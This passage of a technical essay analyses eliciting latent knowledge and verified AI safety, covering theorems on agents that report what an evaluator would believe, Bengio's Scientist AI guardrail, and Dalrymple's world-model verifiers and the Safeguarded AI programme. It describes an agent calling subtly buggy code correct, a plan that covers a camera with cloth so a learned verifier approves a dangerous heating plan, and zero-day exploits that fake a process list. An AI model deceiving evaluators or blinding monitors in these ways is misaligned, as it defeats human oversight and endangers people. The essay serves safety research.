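The proof compares two goals:

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given o, and 0 otherwise

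Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

The engineer's training set contains only short functions, which she always labels correctly, so on S a policy that is best for U is also best for Ũ. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and pursues Ũ in all conditions therefore gets the highest possible score for U on S. It counts as robustly capable there, and an indifferent training strategy may output it. In condition σ̃, somebody submits long functions with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The agent's model represents the bugs but also predicts that the engineer would call the code correct, so the agent answers "correct".

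Friedl and colleagues first prove a more general version, which covers any two goals that call for the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

By construction, this failure involves no model error, and the labels were also correct. In the replacement test, an honest readout removes the failure and better dynamics do not, so the fault is in the readout. Every answer anyone checked had been correct, but the developers had specified the readout only on S and left its behaviour elsewhere to the training procedure.

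The two goals may rarely give different answers in practice, but a planner can search for the cases where they do, as planners have done with errors in their world models.

### What "indifferent" and "may" leave open

A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either. The second theorem follows almost immediately from assuming this indifference. It would hold whether training produced a simulator 1% or 99% of the time, so it is not an estimate of that frequency. Real training procedures reach some solutions more readily than others, so the developers may be able to learn something that removes the indifference.

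The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem by stating that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. A procedure might depend only on behaviour and still produce the honest agent every time, and developers with good reason to believe this would no longer be indifferent.

The first theorem is stronger in this respect because it covers every robustly capable agent and doesn't involve indifference. But it assumes training succeeds completely. A real network that hasn't learned to predict the engineer's blind spots might report the bug and lose a few points.

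Both theorems assume that the person and the AI share the same set of variables and that each question clearly names one of them, so they don't cover the case of mismatched variables from the previous section. They also cover only questions about the value of a variable, not, for example, questions about what causes what. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make honesty harder to guarantee, and would first require defining an honest answer about something the agent's model doesn't contain.

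### Evidence that could break the tie

A training strategy that prefers simple solutions would no longer be indifferent between honest agents and simulators, but its supporters would have to show that the honest agent is simpler. Christiano and colleagues gave reasons to doubt this for large predictors. Researchers could gather some evidence by repeating the training many times and testing each agent on questions whose answers they know but kept out of training. If 100 training runs all produced honest agents, the true rate of simulators would be below about 3%, at 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to the task and training method tested. Extending it to questions that nobody can check would require an explanation of why training favoured honesty.

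Methods that read a model's internals avoid the theorems' limits in another way. In the theorems, the score can depend only on variables that the developers observe, and interpretability research could make parts of the agent's own model observable. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying such feedback in future experiments.

Finding an internal pattern that corresponds to "this code is wrong" would not be enough, because the simulator in the proof has that pattern too. It also has a pattern for "the engineer will call this code wrong", and the two match on every training example. Researchers would have to work out which pattern is which, then show which one determines the answer, for example by changing one and leaving the other alone. The training labels can't distinguish the two patterns, but the way the network computes them might. Only the pattern for the engineer's judgment should depend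 on what the model represents about her, such as how carefully she reads.

Developers can also reduce the number of conditions under which the evaluator errs, for example by running suspicious code for a year and labeling it by what happened. This turns a latent variable into an observed one, but it only helps with facts that eventually become observable, and some of the harm may have happened by then.

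### Separating what someone wrote from what is true

Bengio's programme changes what the system learns to predict. He and others proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop it. Its central part is a predictor Q that estimates how likely a statement y is to be true in a context x:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

The dataset D stays fixed during training. The target P is a Bayesian posterior probability, obtained by starting with a broad prior over explanations of the world, weighted towards short ones, and updating it on all of D. People don't rate the predictor's answers, so there is no evaluator to please in the ordinary sense.

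Because most of what people write is not reliable enough to count as fact, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the data into two kinds of record with different syntax. Direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven statements are recorded as facts. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, which states that a source made a claim at a particular time. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise says that contested claims enter "only as facts about who said what". For example, the dataset might record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. That record is true even though the claim is false.

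The truth of each claim is a latent variable. When the predictor learns from the record "A wrote X", a second program called the explainer proposes statements that might account for it. These must always include "X is true", and might also include that A wants to sell something or belongs to a group that believes X. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and learns from how well they explain the record. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says this forces the network to assign a probability to the underlying claim, even on subjects where the data contain only people's opinions.

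Suppose the predictor's evidence gives a 60% chance that the diamond is in the vault and a 40% chance that a thief has replaced it with a perfect fake. In either case, a guard who looks will write "the diamond is there" with probability 99%. The answer to "the guard will write that the diamond is there" is then 99%, and the answer to "the diamond is there" is 60%. Reading the guard's report does not change the 60%, because the report is equally likely with a real diamond and a fake. A human simulator would report the guard's belief, which this design names separately from the diamond's actual presence.

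The predictor can also answer indirectly, by averaging over the explainer's latent statements z:

P(y) = sum over z of P(z) · P(y | z)

*Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that if a predictor violates this rule, its answers depend on how someone breaks the question down. The training objective for Scientist AI penalises such inconsistencies, which makes it harder to support a false conclusion with plausible steps. However, a consistent set of false beliefs can also satisfy the rule.

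### Trusting only confident answers

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains why he thinks this is enough for safety. He treats the predictor as a classifier with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Its factual training examples are all statements that someone could deduce or measure. He argues that, with enough data and computation, the worst it can do is answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. He accepts that this leaves ELK unsolved, since the system may not reveal all of its knowledge. But a confident "true" or "false" would be reliable, and a cautious system can refuse any action it isn't confident about.

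Whether harm will occur is rarely certain, so Bengio asks about its probability instead. It may be impossible to know whether a fire will break out, but "the posterior probability of a fire is between 1% and 2%" is a mathematical claim about the prior and the data, so it is either true or false. A guardrail could obtain such an interval for each plan and approve the plan only if the whole interval is below the limit.

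Bengio and colleagues define caution precisely using a number ρ. For ρ = 0.1, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%, or above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They prove that the share of such failures falls to zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will be given in use. Most of the difficulty lies in that assumption, which is much harder to satisfy when a planner chooses the questions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest with the planner is hopeless for the guardrail. He wants to train the two together so that the planner gains nothing from plans the guardrail is unsure about.

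If the predictor answers "unknown" about most of the SmartVault's more complicated plans, refusing those plans keeps the diamond safe from the vault's own system but leaves it less well protected against thieves.

### Whether the theorems cover Scientist AI

Friedl and colleagues state in one sentence, without a separate argument, that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both their paper and the 2026 safety paper from Bengio's group, but the safety paper's discussion of ELK responds to the 2021 report and doesn't mention the theorems. There seems to be no published exchange between the two sides yet.

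In principle, Scientist AI avoids the second theorem's premise. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only at the Bayesian posterior, for every question the predictor can receive, including questions about latent variables. Such an objective would give a worse score to any simulator whose answers differ from the posterior, so training would favor the posterior over the simulator. But both this objective and the division of the data into facts and claims are requirements for a future design, and the paper gives no finished algorithm for dividing the data.

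The theorem may still apply because some procedure has to decide which records count as direct measurements or proofs, and that procedure takes the evaluator's role. Suppose everything it certifies in the training data is true, but it would also certify the reading of a tampered-with thermometer. Then "the wax is at 70°C" and "the procedure would certify that the wax is at 70°C" agree on every factual record. If some certified records are already wrong in a predictable way, the case resembles the first theorem. Writing "the thermometer showed 70°C" instead keeps the record true but leaves fewer direct examples of statements about the wax.

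Bengio and colleagues answer with an argument about compression. One fact can explain measurements, paraphrases, translations and the claims of many independent sources, while a hidden second meaning would make the explanation longer and fit the rest of the data less well. Facts also usually cause beliefs, so a good causal model will include the facts. They treat these points as assumptions that need testing on a real system. Bengio also says he can't completely rule out that the meaning of the latent statements could drift.

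The compression argument is convincing for ordinary facts, which leave many traces, but weaker where a careful observer would be mistaken. A good causal model of the vault contains both the diamond's location and the guard's belief about it, and the words "the diamond is there" could refer to either. The guard's belief predicts what he writes better than the location does, so the forced latent variable alone may favour the belief. Measurements and logical consistency favour the actual location, except where the measurements would mislead the observer too. Friedl and colleagues' theorems don't settle which one the words refer to, because they assume a shared language.

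Bengio and colleagues also argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution to ELK. A predictor that wanted to cause a disaster would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, and they expect such predictors to be extremely rare. Their bound is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, their product, the bound, would be one in a million. But a predictor that took "harm" to mean "harm that people would notice" would underestimate every hidden harm without any plan to do so. If that reading is simpler to learn, training will favour it and C may be large. The bound also uses the posterior to measure danger, so it would not count a hazard that the posterior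 misses. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

The tests that Bengio and colleagues propose compare a predictor's answers in the two kinds of syntax and check that the answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. A predictor that had learned what careful people believe might pass, since those beliefs also stay the same under translation. A harder test would use a fact that experts of the time had missed although the evidence was in their records. Researchers could train a predictor on documents from before anyone proposed an eighth planet, including the measured positions of Uranus, and ask it whether an eighth planet exists. If it gave a much higher probability than astronomers of the day would have, that would suggest that its answers in the factual syntax reflect more than opinion. Researchers could not run such a test for a fake diamond that leaves no trace in any record.

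## Proofs of safety relative to a learned world model

Bengio also worked with Dalrymple and colleagues on guaranteed safe AI, a proposal to back each approval with a proof. The design has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier is a program that proves that an AI system meets the specification, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proof is always relative to the world model. If the model is learned and the specification refers to its latent state, plan C in the shed can pass with a valid proof, even though the arm hangs a cloth over the camera and then turns up the heat.

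### What the verifier proves

The formal definition uses a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations O. A policy π chooses each action from the observations and actions so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification φ(π, m) gives a number between 0 and 1 for the policy in that model, such as the highest probability of a fire. The verifier computes or estimates a range for this number, and the system qualifies if the range is acceptable.

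Suppose the model of the shed puts plan A's fire risk between 0.5% and 1.5%. The verifier proves that the risk is at most 1.5%, which is below the 2% limit. The search for a proof may be very complicated, but a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, so people don't have to follow it themselves.

In this definition, the model outputs the state and the observation separately. A policy therefore gains nothing by covering the camera, because the fire is still part of the state. That protection can fail if designers use latent states as S, because the encoder computes latent states from observations.

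### A valid proof for plan C

Take the version of the shed in which the encoder maps every black image to one latent state, and the readout gives that state a fire risk of 0.3%. The verifier has to prove that plan C never reaches a latent state with a risk of 2% or more. It starts from the current latent state z₀, computes the set of latent states that the dynamics allow after each action, and finds the highest readout in those sets. If the readout is at most 1% while the arm fetches the cloth and 0.3% once the image is black, the highest value is at most 1%. The theorem is therefore true and any correct checker accepts the proof, but the real risk of fire is 30%.

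To conclude that the shed is safe, the owner needs five claims, and the proof establishes only two of them.

| Claim | Does the proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| z₀ contains everything relevant about the shed now | No, this depends on the sensors and the encoder |
| From z₀, the model's dynamics lead only to the computed sets | Yes |
| The latent states of the real shed will lie in those sets | Only with a separate limit on model error |
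| The readout is below 2% throughout those sets | Yes |
| Where the readout is below 2%, so is the risk of fire | No, this depends on the encoder and the readout |

In the replacement test, a perfect verifier would therefore change nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for imperfect models. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, a policy proven to meet the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.1% and 100 steps, this is about 90%. For plan C, the result depends on what counts as wrong. The model's predictions of latent states are always right, so if only those count, δ is zero and the rule gives 100%. But the model is badly wrong about fires, an error that can be found only by looking inside the shed. The transfer bound of Mootz and colleagues includes a second margin, the fiber defect,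 for this kind of error.

### What the proposal says about learned models

The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, the closest match for the latent world models in the robot experiments. At level 2, machine learning produces models of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models scientists have already proposed. At level 3, experts audit the models fully. At level 4, the models come with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

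A similar scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. A rule such as "the risk of fire stays below 2%" fits level 4 when a neural network defines "fire". The paper describes such networks as uninterpreted. At level 5 and above, people either audit every part of the specification or write it themselves.

Dalrymple and colleagues are cautious about learning either the world model or the specification. They warn that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and that people usually can't interpret a learned reward model. A proxy for harm may match human judgement in ordinary situations but fail once a planner optimises against it, so a strong planner may need a very accurate specification. For the world model, they suggest keeping a probability distribution over many theories, as Scientist AI would, and favouring theories that survive translation into natural language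 and back.

They also require the world model to cover every possible effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to overestimate the range of those effects. They doubt that a highly accurate model of human behaviour could also be interpretable. The model can stay readable by allowing a whole set of human actions without predicting which one a person will take. The verifier then has to prove safety for every action in the set.

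Overestimating the set of predicted latent states does not stop plan C, because every black image gets the same low readout. To stop it, the modellers would have to consider the real situations that could produce a black image and assume the worst one, a burning shed. The verifier would then reject plan C, but also any plan that runs the heater on an ordinary dark night. Making this assumption requires knowledge about sheds and cameras that the latent space doesn't supply.

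One objection is that the world may be too complicated to model adequately. The paper replies that an AI system has to execute complicated plans reliably to be seriously dangerous, and that if such systems are possible, accurate enough world models probably are too. This is a reasonable argument that accurate models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them.

### A model that people can read

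In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) proposes keeping variables that nobody understands out of both the model and the specification. He states his reasons directly in the post, though he has since called it a largely outdated early draft.

In his plan, AI services write formal models of the world from scientific data and human ideas, and people review each addition much as programmers review code. Some services search for sequences of events that the model allows but that people would find very surprising. Others help people state their requirements formally, or search for events that meet the requirements but that people would strongly disapprove of. In the shed example, the last kind of search might find plan C before anyone runs the heater.

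The plan depends on several hypotheses, including two about the model and the specification. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can fully understand a model accurate enough for the task, in the way they understand existing science. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that understandable features of the model's trajectories are enough to rule out catastrophe. Each feature measures something bad over a whole trajectory, and if all of them stay near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity survives. In the shed, the features might be the highest temperature of any board and the amount of smoke that reaches a person. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple says specifying the absence of a catastrophe is still hard, but easier than specifying everything people value.

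He finds Scientific Sufficiency much more plausible than eliciting latent knowledge from a trained policy. He argues that a good policy can be far more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of Go are short, but nobody can write down everything a program needs to play Go better than any person. If people have to understand only the rules, they can discard whatever a learning system has found that doesn't fit into a readable model. Simplifying a policy in the same way would remove much of its skill. The verifier can instead check the whole policy against the readable model, so nobody has to interpret the policy.

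This avoids having to find a "diamond" or a "fire" in a trained network, although Dalrymple notes that his plan shares some research questions with that search, such as where human and learned concepts diverge. As in the jade example, the model loses any distinction that people don't draw, but mistakes become easier to locate. If the model has separate variables for the cloth, the image and the fire, and the verifier still approves plan C, then either the specification is wrong or some equation or starting assumption about the shed is, and people can look for the error.

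Learned components are used again at a later stage. Checking every state of a detailed model would take too long, so the verifier has to group states into cells. In the comments on his list, Dalrymple expects learning to supply most or all of this grouping. He argues that the resulting limits can still be sound relative to the detailed model. One method gives each cell a range of probabilities that covers every state in it. Suppose the chance that a board catches fire in the next minute is between 0.01% and 0.05% across one cell. The verifier uses 0.05% throughout, so half an hour in that cell has a risk of at most about 1.5%. If a coarser cell raises the upper figure to 0.1%, the limit becomes about 3%, and the verifier rejects a plan that may be safe. The encoder in the shed can't be checked this way, because it groups real situations that nobody has written down.

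Dalrymple expects that if one of his hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment. That is plausible if people can't understand the model or the verifier can't find a proof, but less so if people understand and approve a model that leaves something out, because the proof may still succeed.

### Software flaws that nobody has found

Dalrymple writes in his post that checking a plan against the whole formal model already rules out tampering with physical sensors. This holds only for tampering that the model describes, and software is a difficult case. For example, if the specification requires a screen to show correctly which programs are running on a computer, a plan might display a false list by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Critics have objected that the world model would have to contain every such flaw, or someone would have to prove that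 the computer has none.

One reply is that the verifier can refuse any action unless the model rules out, with high confidence, that the action exploits an unknown flaw. The model then needs no list of flaws. The verifier might accept a command to open a short text file and refuse one to open a strangely formatted video. Proving this for one action at a time is easier than proving that the whole system has no flaws. It is hard to do this without refusing most useful actions, and it is unclear whether any current method comes close.

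Dalrymple's list suggests verifying the computing environment before training a dangerous model in it. It cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that this is possible. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), formally verified components from that work withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some verified systems through their hardware. They therefore favour proofs that also cover the hardware, and sensors that reliably reveal tampering.

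These replies are strongest for computers, because engineers have specified what each instruction should do. Nobody has a comparable description of everything that could block a camera's view of a stack of boards. A cautious verifier could still demand proof that the view stays clear, but only if someone has thought of that requirement.

### The worst case over several models

Dalrymple's proposal also protects against mistakes in the model by using many models. The verifier works with a credal set, a collection of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members, and a plan has to be safe under all of them. A comment on Dalrymple's post describes the hope that this set "contains something pretty close to reality". The comment also says that the defence depends on the set containing, for every harmful plan, some model that represents the harm in the terms the specification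 uses.

Models that share one blind readout don't meet this condition. This conclusion is an inference from the definition, illustrated here with invented numbers, and neither Dalrymple nor his co-authors report it as a result. Suppose three models of the shed make different predictions about how fast wood heats up, but use the same camera, encoder and readout:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst case | Result at a 2% limit |
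|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low heat | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% | accepted |
| B: high heat | 20% | 30% | 45% | 45% | refused |
| C: cloth, then high heat | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | accepted |

The models disagree about the risk of plan B, and using the highest estimate keeps the two lower ones from putting the shed at risk. Under plan C, all three models predict a black image, which the shared readout converts to the same 0.3% risk, so the worst case and any weighted average are also 0.3%. A thousand models with different heating rates would also approve plan C.

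If model 3 also has a heat sensor and a readout that uses it, its estimate for plan C might be 30%. That becomes the worst case, and the verifier refuses the plan. One such model is enough even in a large set. With 19 blind models at 0.3% and one at 30%, the worst case is still 30%, but the average is about 1.8%, and a verifier that used it would approve plan C. The usefulness of the worst case therefore depends on including models with different information about the harm.

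### Verification on learned latent dynamics

Some recent work tries to prove properties of learned latent spaces directly. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) covers both the dynamics and the translation of the specification. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and reconstructs it, and requires the latent space to correctly represent the regions that matter in the real state space. It also allows a latent state to have several possible successors, which suits a case like the opaque bottle of rice. But engineers have to define the regions of the real state space in advance, which is difficult for a harm such as a spill.

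*From Points to Sets* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the present state. An ordinary certificate may hold at the estimated latent state but fail at the true one, so the method checks the barrier function at the worst point in a set of latent states. The result covers every state within the assumed uncertainty. It would not by itself deal with a hidden variable that the encoder drops. Mootz and colleagues point out that the encoder determines the fiber (the set of true states that it maps to the same latent state), which may be unbounded, and that better sensing doesn't shrink it.

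*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans from observations such as images. It uses conformal calibration to limit the errors of the latent dynamics and keep plans within familiar parts of the latent space. It also calibrates the readouts that represent the safety constraints, so it covers errors that a limit on dynamics error alone would miss. The paper reports that its method was safer and reached more goals than the methods it was compared against. But its guarantees are probabilistic, and if people had labelled the shed's black images as safe, calibration against those labels would confirm the mistake.

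*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) makes a longer-term proposal to combine learned models with readable ones. It describes agents that keep measuring how well their simplified model matches the environment. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data about it.

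Delgrange also suggests that language models could write small world models as programs, which a verifier would check and return with counterexamples. For changes to a policy, he draws on methods that retain every plausible model that fits the data and accept a change only if it improves the policy under all of them. This rule can fail in the shed example too, because if the data contain only camera images and labels based on them, every model that fits the data may fail to represent the same fire. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a complete system.

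### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to put Dalrymple's ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann has taken over as programme director. It has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its supporters hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI capabilities had advanced faster than he expected. A separate team to develop specialised AI for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile, because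 ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA dropped that part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and proof.

Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects of that kind will run to completion. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The projects include work on code used in millions of Android devices and on methods for containing AI agents.

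The tools are still meant to cover physical systems eventually, including those controlled by neural networks. One approach uses neural certificates, learned functions whose validity implies that a system has a required property. Training finds the function, and a small trusted program checks it. A badly trained certificate should therefore fail the check, but the check depends on the accuracy of the explicit model.

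Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also funding ways for people to examine those assumptions, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. Like the earlier checks on prediction error, such a monitor would fail to detect a fire behind the cloth.

The shift to cybersecurity makes early success more likely, because programs have states that people defined and can inspect. It also makes these projects a weak test of Scientific Sufficiency for harms such as fires, spills and injuries. In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple once gave his overall plan about a 30% chance of working in time.
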